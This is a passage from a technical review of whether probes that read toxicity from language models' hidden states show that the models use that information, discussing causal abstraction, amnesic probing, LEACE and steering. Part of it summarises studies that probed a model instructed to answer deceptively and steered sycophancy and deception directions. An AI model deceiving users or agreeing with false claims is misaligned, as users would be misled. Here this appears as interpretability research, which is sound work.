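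The reversal is possible because comparing attributes averages out the differences between models, and vice versa. Neither correlation can therefore be inferred from the other, and any combination of signs can occur. In the real data, the likely causes also differ. Word sensitivity and the frequency of each kind of toxicity can explain much of the pattern across attributes, while instruction tuning can explain much of the one across models.

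Causation could also explain both signs. The attribute comparison used only pre-trained models, which tend to match the tone of their prompts. These models might use information about toxicity to continue in the same tone, while tuned models might use it to avoid doing so. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the attribute comparison on tuned models alone. If encoding toxicity helps those models avoid it, the correlation across attributes should weaken or turn negative.

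*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports a similar reversal for reasoning behaviours, such as self-correction and hypothesis testing. It trained linear probes to detect these behaviours in two versions of Qwen3-4B. For reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, it correlated the probes' performance on each behaviour with a behavioural measure it calls Behavioral Lift. The rank correlation was +0.86 in the version trained to reason at length and −0.71 in the instruction-tuned one. The p-values, 0.014 and 0.071, suggest that only about seven behaviours were compared, so the negative correlation could be due to chance. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the relationship between decodability and behaviour stays the same when training changes.

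### Changing the conditions for a single model

In three case studies, Waldis and colleagues keep the model fixed and vary something else, or follow one model through its training.

**Prompt wording.** They asked the six instruction-tuned models to complete each text using four wordings of the request, two of which are identical as printed. On toxic prompts, toxicity varied by up to ±0.09, most in Llama-3.1-Instruct. The paper lists this value under Insult, but the table's columns seem to be in the wrong order. The column labelled Identity Attack has the highest EMT on non-toxic prompts for every model, as General Toxicity does elsewhere, and by the same reasoning the ±0.09 probably belongs to Profanity. Information strength varied far less, by about 0.001 in the Input scenario and 0.02 in the Output scenario.

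Probe results should change little in the Input scenario, because the text is the same under every wording and only a few words of the request differ. But the result shows that a model's toxicity can change considerably while its encoding of the input stays almost constant. The differences in Llama-3.1-Instruct's toxicity between wordings are therefore not due to a large change in how decodable the prompt's toxicity is.

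The request to complete the text seems to matter more than its exact wording. Averaging the six attributes, we calculate an EMT on toxic prompts of 0.53 for OLMo-2-Instruct in this case study, compared with 0.36 in the main comparison. Five of the six tuned models are more toxic here, while Llama-2-Chat falls from 0.21 to 0.15, and the group's average rises from 0.33 to 0.41. The request may not explain the whole change, because the case study may differ in other ways, such as the choice of prompts.

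**Numerical precision.** Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. Waldis and colleagues compared the pre-trained OLMo at full precision, half precision and four bits per weight. EMT changed by at most 0.01 on any attribute, and information strength also changed very little.

**Training checkpoints.** They also measured OLMo at six earlier pre-training checkpoints. By our calculation, its average EMT on toxic prompts was 0.50 at the first checkpoint, labelled 5,000 steps, and 0.57 after 100,000 steps. It then stayed between 0.57 and 0.58. Information strength was also close to its final level by 100,000 steps, and later training mainly made the probes agree more closely with one another.

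Most of the change thus happens before 100,000 steps. If information strength rose during that period, as one would expect while a model learns language, then encoding and toxicity increased together within a single model, which is the opposite of the correlation across models. This also would not show that encoding causes toxicity, because a model that has barely learned to write is bad at both recognising and producing insults.

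These case studies mostly concern whether the measurements are stable, not whether the correlation is. A probe can give the same information strength under every wording and precision, and the correlation between information strength and EMT could still vanish in twelve other models.

The wording results suggest that the correlation is less stable than the encoding. If we replace the tuned models' EMT with the values from the prompt-wording study and leave everything else unchanged, including the information strengths, the correlation between instruction tuning and EMT weakens from −0.94 to −0.76. The old and new EMT values correlate at 0.92, so rephrasing the request could change the main result, the published correlation of −0.89, to anything from about −0.63 to almost −1.

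### Whether anyone has replicated the correlation

As of October 2026, no independent replication of the model-level correlations appears to have been published. Waldis and colleagues reported the same −0.89 and +0.71 in an earlier submission of their paper, but that is not a separate result. All twelve models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none is newer than 2024.

A replication would be most useful if it concentrated on instruction-tuned models, because they differ in toxicity and are the kind most people use. By our calculation, researchers would need about 20 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.6 within that group, and about 29 for −0.5. Finding 20 independent ones could be difficult, because many of the available models share a base model or were trained on each other's output. Perspective closes at the end of 2026, so a later study would also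 need a different scorer.

### Precedents from research on gender bias

Researchers studying gender bias faced the same problem earlier. They measured bias both in a model's internal representations and in its behaviour, and many assumed that the two were correlated.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this assumption on hundreds of models. They used word embeddings that give each word one fixed vector, and measured bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares, for example, how close male and female words are to words about careers and families. They made the embeddings more or less biased, either by removing up to 5% of the training text or by moving the vectors after training. Each time, they trained a system on the altered embeddings and measured whether it treated groups differently.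 The systems performed either coreference resolution (working out whom a word such as "she" refers to) or hate speech detection, in English and Spanish.

The correlation between WEAT and biased behaviour was moderately high in a few conditions, but absent or negative in most. These results are stronger evidence than a comparison of existing models, because the researchers changed the embeddings and kept the rest of the system the same.

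Part of the mismatch came from comparing different kinds of bias. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the behavioural tests, so that both measures covered the same bias. Correlations then rose to moderate or high for coreference but stayed near zero for hate speech. Even for coreference, an embedding with a WEAT score of 0 could lead to biased behaviour. Whether an internal measure correlates with behaviour therefore depends on the task.

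The closest precedent for comparing whole models is *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022), which compared 19 language models and found that internal and behavioural measures of fairness do not necessarily correlate, even after correcting for mismatched measures, noisy test data and differences in experimental set-up. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviewed this literature and noted that different internal measures can give conflicting results, and that an internal score can change without a change in behaviour.

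Probes have done better than WEAT in at least one study. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, 2022) trained the language model RoBERTa on tasks using either the original data or data altered to reduce gender bias. They then measured how easily a probe could extract gender from the hidden states. For this they used the compression measure that Waldis and colleagues later adopted as a check.

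For coreference, when the researchers added gender-swapped copies of examples to the original training data, compression fell from 1.98 to 1.50, and the performance gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 6.63 to 2.30 points. Across the four versions of the training data, we calculate a correlation of more than 0.99 between compression and this gap. There are only four data points, but the correlation is clearly positive. Models that encoded gender more strongly behaved in a more biased way, whereas in the toxicity study stronger encoding of the input goes with better behaviour.

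This result also depended on which texts the probe used. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the correlation tests for one of the tasks, but used different datasets for the internal and behavioural measures. The correlation disappeared, with an $r^2$ of 0.025. Waldis and colleagues measure encoding and toxicity on the same prompts, so their correlation might also disappear if the probes used different texts. One could check this by training and testing the probes on a separate collection of toxic and harmless texts, then correlating their performance with the existing EMT values.

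*The Birth of Bias* (2022) directly changed the gender bias in the input embeddings of an older type of language model and found that bias in a later task changed too. Because this was an intervention rather than a correlation across models, it is evidence of a causal link, but only for that level of representation.

In their second task, predicting a person's occupation from a short biography, Orgad and colleagues found a much weaker relation between encoding and behaviour. One method of reducing bias dropped training examples until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women. A measure of how closely the model's errors followed gender stereotypes then fell from 0.76 to 0.32, but compression fell only slightly, from 4.12 to 3.57. When they retrained only the final classification layer, the bias measure rose back to 0.70. The hidden states had still contained the information about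 gender, but the earlier classification layer had made less use of it.

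## Why information that can be read need not be used

A language model may likewise leave some of its information about toxicity unused, and a probe would still find it. To conclude from the correlations that encoding toxicity affects what a model writes, one has to accept three inferences:

1. A probe predicts toxicity scores from the hidden states, so the model represents toxicity.
2. The model represents toxicity, so it uses this information when it writes.
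3. Stronger encoding goes with more toxic text across attributes and with less toxic text across models, so the encoding drives the toxicity.

A probe may detect something that tends to accompany toxicity rather than toxicity itself, or the model may represent toxicity without using it. Even if the model does use it, differences in how strongly models encode toxicity may be unrelated to how toxic their output is.

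### A network with two unused units

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a tiny network in which information is perfectly decodable but has no effect. The network takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9, called $i$, $j$ and $k$, and outputs their sum. Between input and output it has three units:

$$u_1 = i + j, \qquad u_2 = i + j + k, \qquad u_3 = k$$

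The output is a weighted sum of the units, with weights of 0, 1 and 0:

$$\text{output} = 0 \cdot u_1 + 1 \cdot u_2 + 0 \cdot u_3$$

For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers $i + j$ without error, and a probe on the third recovers $k$. Someone who saw only these probe results could reasonably conclude that the network adds 2 and 3 first and then adds 4, since 5 + 4 = 9. But setting the first unit to 100 or the third to 0 leaves the output at 9, because only the middle unit affects it.

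Geiger and colleagues test such hypotheses with interchange interventions, which replace a unit's value for one input with its value for another. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the first unit holds 3 and the output is 6. For 4, 5 and 6, the first unit holds 9. If the network added the first unit to $k$, inserting this 9 into the first run would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12, but the output stays at 6.

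The unused units nevertheless correlate with the output. If the three inputs are independent and every digit is equally likely, they all have the same variance $v$, and we calculate

$$r(u_1, \text{output}) = \frac{2v}{\sqrt{2v \times 3v}} = 0.82$$

For the third unit, the correlation is 0.58. The highest correlation between information strength and EMT across attributes is 0.81, which is close to 0.82 by coincidence. But the 0.82 does mean that a correlation of this size can occur when the information has no effect.

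Geiger and colleagues also compared probes with interchange interventions on BERT, an earlier language model. They had trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it answered 88.5% of the test examples correctly. They looked for information about how the object phrases of the two sentences relate, such as whether one is more general than the other. Probes found this information in nearly all the locations they examined, but interchange interventions succeeded in only a few. Correcting the probe results for selectivity made no qualitative difference.

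These interventions may underestimate how many locations the model uses, because changing one copy of the information can have little effect if the model has another elsewhere. Still, how well a probe performed at a location was a poor guide to whether that location mattered.

### Encoding what a task does not require

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether models encode information they do not need by training networks on data in which one property was useless. The task was again to judge whether one sentence follows from another. From 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was the same in every example, so it could not help a network choose an answer.

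For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on the same number of mixed-tense pairs, then probed both networks for tense. They repeated this for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. The table gives probe accuracy for a network that averages the hidden states over a sentence, as the main toxicity study did. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property was constant in training |
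|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probes did almost equally well whether or not the property could have helped the network. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. When a version trained on all the pairs started with random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. In language models, the embeddings of swear words could likewise supply some of the information about toxicity.

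Unused information can also come from sources other than embeddings. In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues had a network judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a c, with accuracy well above chance. The probe did worse when the network's hidden states were smaller, while the network's accuracy on its own task stayed about the same. The hidden states in these tests had between 10 and 600 entries. Those in the toxicity study have about 4,000, which leaves plenty of room for unused information.

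These networks were older and simpler than the models in the toxicity study. The control data also probably still contained some present-tense sentences, because the automatic tense labels agreed with the reference labels only 89% of the time. We also have good reason to expect language models to use toxicity information more than these networks used tense, because it helps them continue a prompt in the same tone. But we can't infer from this how much of the information found by a probe the model uses.

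Earlier research gives mixed evidence on whether language models use the information that probes can read. In an experiment described by Belinkov, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a model's hidden states. The model then did better on sentences testing subject-verb agreement, so the probe had found information the model used. Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that models tended to make predictions consistent with the properties that were easiest to extract, as measured by description length. But when Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties that probes could read well, the model's performance did not necessarily fall much.

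### Probes that rely on a correlated feature

A successful probe also may not show that the model represents toxicity, because the probe may have learned to detect something else. It might do so because the other feature improves its accuracy, but *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the right feature alone gives 100% accuracy.

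Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training example. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, one for toxicity and one for swearing, and the training data consist of four invented texts:

| Text | Toxicity entry | Swearing entry | Distance using toxicity alone | Distance using both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
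| Insult with a swear word | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Threat without one | 3 | −1 | 3.00 | 1.41 |
| Polite remark | −1 | −1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Friendly joke with a swear word | −3 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.41 |

The sign of the toxicity entry is enough to classify every text correctly. But a probe that uses only the toxicity entry has a margin of 1.00, while one that weights both entries equally has a margin of 1.41, the largest possible here. Training therefore favours the probe that relies partly on swearing. A mildly friendly sentence with a swear word might have entries of −0.5 and 1, and this probe would wrongly classify it as toxic.

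The swearing entry only has to predict toxicity correctly for the texts nearest the boundary. It can be wrong for others, as it is for two of the four texts in the example, the threat and the joke.

Kumar and colleagues also found signs in real models that probes for one property can pick up features a classifier needs for its own task. They trained classifiers that did not use a certain property, trained probes for that property, and repeatedly subtracted the probes' directions from the hidden states. If the probes had found only the unused property, the classifiers' accuracy should not have changed. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradicted each other, and the property was the presence of negations such as "never". Its accuracy fell to the level of guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data, but not when they were uncorrelated. On two tasks with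 Twitter posts, accuracy fell below 60%.

The proof does not apply directly to the toxicity probes, which predict a score instead of sorting texts into two classes. A probe that minimises squared error would give swearing no weight if the toxicity entry predicted the score exactly, but no feature is likely to do that for Perspective's scores. Waldis and colleagues also use dropout, which favours spreading the weight over several correlated inputs because any of them may be missing at a given training step.

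To measure how far a classifier relies on a correlated feature, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score:

$$\psi = \left| 1 - \frac{A}{A^*} \right|$$

For a probe, $A$ is its accuracy on texts that reverse the usual correlation, and $A^*$ is a comparison probe's accuracy on the same texts when that probe cannot use the correlated feature. For toxicity, the test texts would be friendly sentences with swear words and toxic ones without. Researchers could train the comparison probe only on texts without swear words. If the ordinary probe classified 60% of the test texts correctly and the comparison probe 80%, $\psi$ would be 0.25. A $\psi$ near zero would make it more credible that information strength measures toxicity and not just swearing.

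### Four structures behind one correlation

Even a probe that reads toxicity accurately does not explain why encoding and output are correlated. The table shows four causal structures that would each produce a correlation, and how changing only the encoded toxicity would affect the output in each case.

| Structure | How the correlation arises | Effect of changing only the encoded toxicity |
|---|---|---|
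| Encoding causes output | The model uses toxicity information to choose its words | The output changes |
| Prompt wording causes both | Swear words help the probe and also make further swearing more likely | None |
| Training causes both | Instruction tuning changes the hidden states and separately teaches polite answers | None |
| The probe reads a proxy | The model uses a related feature, such as the presence of swear words, and the probe reads that feature too | None, but changing the related feature changes the output |

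Prompt wording is the more obvious alternative explanation in the comparison across attributes, and training is the more obvious one in the comparison across models. In the Forward scenario, causation could even run backwards, because a refusal in the output can make the prompt's toxicity easier to read.

The proxy structure is the hardest to distinguish from real use of toxicity information. If researchers shift the hidden states along a direction the probe has found, they also shift the proxy. The output then changes, and they may conclude that the model uses toxicity information when it uses only information about swear words.

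Several of these structures can operate at once. If all relations are linear and each variable has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between encoding and toxicity with one common cause is

$$r = \beta + a\,c$$

Here $\beta$ is the effect of encoding on toxicity, $a$ is the correlation between the common cause and the encoding, and $c$ is the common cause's own effect on toxicity. The correlation between encoding and toxicity alone does not establish even the direction of the effect. A correlation of 0.8 could come from $\beta = 0.8$ with no common cause, from $\beta = 0.2$ and $a\,c = 0.6$, or from $\beta = -0.1$ and $a\,c = 0.9$. In the last case, strengthening the encoding would make the output slightly less toxic.

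### Graded relations

One could argue that if toxicity changes steadily with the strength of the encoding, the encoding probably contributes to the toxicity. In medicine, such a dose-response relation counts as evidence for a cause. Heavy smokers develop lung cancer more often than light smokers, which makes it more likely that smoking is responsible.

But a confounder that varies by degrees also produces a graded relation. In the three-unit network, the output averages 9.5 when the first unit holds 5, 10.5 when it holds 6, and 11.5 when it holds 7, yet changing the first unit does not change the output. A graded relation is stronger evidence that smoking causes cancer, because it is hard to think of another factor that rises with the number of cigarettes and could explain so much cancer. Such factors are easy to find for toxicity, since word sensitivity and average prompt scores both vary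 by degrees across attributes.

Across models, the relation may not even be graded, since the gap between pre-trained and instruction-tuned models could account for it.

A real cause also doesn't have to change the output gradually. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied how the chat model Gemma 2-2B-it writes JSON, a format for structured data, in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. By default, the model wraps the JSON in code fences, markers that set off a block of code. The researchers added a chosen direction to the model's hidden states at different strengths. The model always wrote the fences at strengths below 2.5 and never wrote them above 3.5.

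A dose-response relation is much stronger evidence of causation when researchers set the dose themselves, as Galeone and colleagues did. For their correlations, Waldis and colleagues measured how strongly models encode information about toxicity but did not vary it.

### When encoding and toxicity are uncorrelated

A correlation near zero would not prove that a model doesn't use toxicity information. A good thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather, so the heating's output barely correlates with the room's temperature, even though the room would soon get cold without heating.

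A tuned model could work in a similar way. Suppose that, without any information about toxicity, its worst continuation would score 0.6 after a toxic prompt and 0.2 after a harmless one. If the model uses the information to lower the first score by 0.4, both continuations score about 0.2. Encoded toxicity and output toxicity are then uncorrelated over prompts, but removing the information would raise the score after toxic prompts back to 0.6. The low toxicity correlation (TC) of tuned models on toxic prompts, 0.11, is compatible with this mechanism, but also with a model that answers politely whatever the prompt.

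The correlation across models could be missing because every model encodes toxicity well enough. If an information strength of 0.6 were sufficient to recognise an insult and avoid replying with another, models with strengths of 0.75 and 0.85 might be equally polite, even though both used the information.

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one. This is reasonable when a probe cannot find a property at all, although a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in another form. The suggestion does not apply when two measures are uncorrelated.

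### Comparing detection with control

Three studies from 2026 directly compared what probes detect in chat models with what controls the output. They can show how much the two differ for truthfulness, made-up facts, output format, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim). They cannot show whether the two differ for toxicity, which none of them covers.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into many simpler features, to obtain 16,384 features at one layer. They ranked these features twice, first by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and then by how sensitive the model's answer was to each of them.

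The two rankings had little in common. Of the 200 highest features in each, 22 were the same. Chance would give two or three, so the overlap was real but small. Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

| Analysis | Features high in both rankings | Features high only for the probe | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, 16 features | 13% | 6% | 1% |
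| Average over five repetitions | 10.5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Held-out statements | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

Removing 54 features that were high in both rankings raised the share of flipped answers to 27%. Removing features that were high only for the probe flipped fewer answers, even though it changed the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the features high in both.

Part of this difference was to be expected, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. The gap was also narrower on held-out statements. Features that only the probe ranked highly still flipped answers several times as often as random ones, so some of what the probe detected did influence the answers. But the features with the most weight in the probe were mostly not the ones with the most influence on the model, which is harder to explain away. Selecting features partly by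 how active they were flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the probe's top features.

These results also suggest that removing more features does not always have a larger effect. The number of flipped answers rose until Tiwari and colleagues had removed about 96 shared features and then fell, because the later features pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

For the JSON format, Galeone and colleagues found that the same direction both distinguished fenced from unfenced output and removed the fences when they added it. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

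Galeone and colleagues found that detecting questions about made-up facts did not guarantee control over the model's answers. They asked the model about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. But when they added the average difference between the hidden states for invented and real places, the model refused less often and made up more answers. Another detection direction, built from the output weights of cautious and confident opening words, reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%.

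They also measured the angle between this second detection direction and one that makes the model refuse. The cosine similarity was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees, and it stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. They interpret this as a small but reproducible alignment, but it may come from their word lists. Both directions add the output weights of "I" and subtract those of "The", while one adds those of "It" and the other subtracts them. We calculate that these overlaps alone would give a cosine of 0.11 if the weights for different words were unrelated and equally large. The shared words would also explain why the value was so stable across models.

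The failed attempt to control the model with a perfect detector is better evidence than the angle. Galeone and colleagues warn that the angle does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. Two of their own detectors were almost at right angles to each other, since many different directions can detect the same thing.

A good probe can give weight to entries that contain no information about the property it detects. Suppose one entry of a hidden state holds toxicity plus sentence length, and another holds sentence length alone. The best estimate of toxicity subtracts the second entry from the first. The second entry gets a large weight only because it cancels the effect of length, and steering along the direction given by the probe's weights would also change whatever the model does with length. If toxic and harmless texts had the same average length, using the difference between their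 average hidden states would avoid this, because the second entry of that difference would be zero.

This is one reason to expect trained classifiers to detect better and differences of averages to steer better. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested that expectation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of a model in the toxicity study. They used both methods to compute directions from matched examples, then tested each direction for detection and steering. To make the comparison fair, they scaled every direction so that one unit moved the average example without the behaviour to the average example with it.

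The expected pattern held for deception and high-stakes situations but reversed for sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the reversal partly to the training data, so neither method is reliably better for either purpose. They also found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection. If toxicity behaves similarly, the layer with the highest information strength need not be the one where that information most affects what the model writes.

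## Interventions on the running model

Waldis and colleagues tested whether the link between encoding and toxicity is causal by making the pre-trained OLMo skip one layer at a time, from layer 2 to layer 10, and measuring the toxicity of its output. They chose these layers because they encode toxicity particularly strongly, and used only one model because the experiment requires a lot of computation. If they used all 22,000 prompts, each skipped layer required 550,000 new continuations.

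The output generally became more toxic when the model skipped a layer. EMT rose by 2.0 on average over the nine layers and by 6.2 when the model skipped layer 7. The rise reached 16.0 for Profanity, while Threat changed little. The paper doesn't state the unit, but EMT cannot exceed 1, so the figures are probably hundredths and the average rise would be 0.02. In the main comparison, OLMo's EMT was 0.58 on toxic prompts and 0.25 on non-toxic ones.

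Waldis and colleagues conclude that information about input toxicity "causally enables language models to generate less toxic text". This conclusion would follow if skipping a layer removed information about toxicity and little else.

### What skipping a layer removes

When the model skips layer 7, the state after layer 6 goes to layer 8 without layer 7's contribution $\mathcal{F}_7$:

$$h_7 = h_6 \quad \text{instead of} \quad h_7 = h_6 + \mathcal{F}_7(h_6)$$

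Removing layer 7's output leaves everything that the embedding and the first six layers wrote. Information strength changes only gradually from layer to layer, so a probe on the state after layer 6 would probably do almost as well as one on the state after layer 7. Layer 8 may therefore receive nearly as much decodable information about toxicity as it did before the removal.

Skipping layer 7 removes everything the layer computes, including what is unrelated to toxicity. Suppose one entry of a hidden state tracks toxicity and another tracks grammar. The state after layer 6 is (3, 1), and layer 7 would add (0.2, 2). Skipping the layer leaves the state at (3, 1) instead of (3.2, 3), so the toxicity entry hardly changes while the grammar entry is two thirds lower. All later layers also receive a state unlike those they received in training.

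Waldis and colleagues do not report probing the model again after skipping a layer, so they have not shown that the intervention reduced the information about toxicity in the model. They also do not report a measure of fluency, such as perplexity, which is low when a model predicts ordinary text well.

The experiment also lacks a control, such as skipping late layers, where information strength is lower. If that had raised EMT just as much, the amount of toxicity information in a layer would be a poor explanation for the rise.

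Chance is a smaller concern. With 22,000 prompts, the standard error of EMT is at most $0.5/\sqrt{22{,}000} \approx 0.003$, so sampling error would be unlikely to explain a rise of 0.02. However, layer 7 accounts for much of the rise, and we calculate that the other eight layers average about 1.5. The rise of 16.0 for Profanity is the highest of up to 54 combinations of layer and attribute, so it probably overstates the typical effect.

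### How damage can change toxicity

A model that writes slightly worse can easily get a higher EMT, because EMT uses only the most toxic of 25 continuations. In an earlier example, a model wrote an obscene word at 0.2% of positions, which gave a 63% chance of at least one obscene word across 25 continuations. If skipping a layer made its word choice slightly more random and raised the rate to 0.3%, the chance would be 78%. If an obscene continuation scores 0.8 higher than a harmless one, EMT would rise by about 0.12, even though the model writes only one more obscene word per thousand positions.

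General damage to the model could raise Profanity a lot and Threat very little, because random errors would rarely produce a threat. Waldis and colleagues interpret this pattern as a stronger causal effect for explicit kinds of toxicity.

Damaging a model can also make its output look less toxic. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) concerns models that generate proteins, some of them biologically toxic. Adding a "toxicity" direction to the hidden states lowered the share of toxic proteins, but so did removing it. If the direction had selectively controlled toxicity, the two edits should have had opposite effects. Steering also made the proteins less plausible. The paper concludes that toxicity scores alone cannot distinguish a real improvement from a general breakdown.

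The layer-skipping result is also hard to reconcile with another claim in the main study. Waldis and colleagues compared attributes in pre-trained models only and concluded that encoding an attribute more strongly increases toxicity. If so, removing the information from the pre-trained OLMo should have made its output less toxic. The result agrees better with the correlation across models. However, instruction tuning may explain much of that correlation, and the experiment included no instruction-tuned model.

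The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that something layers 2 to 10 compute makes OLMo's output slightly less toxic, and that layer 7 contributes most. No probe could have shown this causal effect, but the computation might just as well concern grammar or topic as toxicity. To find out, researchers need an edit that removes only the information about toxicity.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed such an edit for grammatical properties. Their method has four steps:

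1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Remove the direction the probe uses. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the edited state is $h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$.
3. Train a new probe on the edited states and remove its direction too. Repeat until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common class.
4. Let the model continue from the edited states and measure how its behaviour changes.

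Any edit may harm a model, so Elazar and colleagues compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. As a second control, they gave the removed property back as an explicit label and retrained the part of the model after the edit. If performance recovered, the missing property was enough to explain the drop.

One study applied the method to the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. The unedited model did so 94% of the time.

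| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
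| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing this information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, we calculate a rank correlation of −0.09 between probe accuracy and how much accuracy the model lost when the property was removed. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the results do not support the idea that a model relies most on the information a probe detects most accurately.

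Erased information can also reappear in later layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The edit removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers can apparently rebuild the property from what is left. To show that information about toxicity is gone, researchers would therefore have to probe the layers after the edited one as well.

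The method's main weakness is that it removes too much. Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, so many that even random removal nearly destroyed the model. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. For two of them, random removal did more damage than removing the property. With fine-grained part-of-speech tags, accuracy fell to 4.9% after random removal and to 14.6% after targeted removal.

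The next experiments used two newer methods that need to remove only about one direction per class. With LEACE, one of these methods, removing information about fine-grained parts of speech lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 71.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 94.0%. The smaller edit made it much clearer that the model uses this information.

### Least-squares concept erasure

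*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which makes the smallest edit of its kind that stops any linear probe from predicting a property better than a constant guess. The method rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that covary with the property, and then undoes the rescaling.

For a single toxicity score, we can write the whole procedure as one formula. Let $\mu$ be the average hidden state, $c$ the list of covariances between each entry and the score, and $w$ the weights of a least-squares probe for the score. The edited state is

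$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot c}\; c$$

The numerator is the difference between the probe's estimate for a text and the average estimate. The edit cancels this difference by moving the state along $c$ rather than along the probe's weights, which it uses to measure the toxicity.

In the earlier example, the first entry of the hidden state holds toxicity plus length, and the second holds length alone. If toxicity and length are independent and each is either 1 or −1, a toxic, long text has the state (2, 1). The probe's weights are $w = (1, -1)$, and since only the first entry covaries with toxicity, $c = (1, 0)$. The formula changes the state to (1, 1), where both entries hold only the length.

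If we instead remove the probe's own direction, as amnesic probing does, the state becomes (1.5, 1.5). Each entry now holds length plus half the toxicity, so a new probe can still partly recover the toxicity. Removing the new probe's direction gives (0, 0), which erases both the toxicity and the length. Repeated removal can therefore destroy information that it was meant to preserve.

LEACE also works for continuous scores, as long as the probe's error is measured as squared error, so researchers would not have to divide prompts into toxic and non-toxic ones. Its guarantee covers only linear probes, so a model might still use toxicity information stored in another form. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score may still help to rank the members of two groups even when the groups have the same average hidden state. Researchers should therefore test the erasure with a ranking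 measure too.

Erasing a property at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can recover it. The LEACE paper therefore also erases properties at every layer, starting with the first, and fits each edit to the hidden states that result from the earlier edits. Erasing part-of-speech information this way in LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Using SAL, an older method, to erase the same information raised the error to 3.24, so SAL alone would have made the model seem to depend much more on parts of speech.

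They call for tests that use narrower concepts and measure behaviour. Toxicity would be a suitable concept, but it is hard to predict whether removing information about it would make a model's output more or less toxic. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) warn that a model which can no longer distinguish toxic from non-toxic text might write toxic text more often, which would also follow from Waldis and colleagues' conclusion. But if a model uses the information mainly to match the tone of its prompts, removing it should make the output less toxic after toxic prompts.

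### Steering and dampening neurons

To make a model less toxic, Singh and colleagues recommend steering instead of erasure. They prove that the smallest suitable edit adds the same vector to every toxic state:

$$h' = h + \mu_{\text{non-toxic}} - \mu_{\text{toxic}}$$

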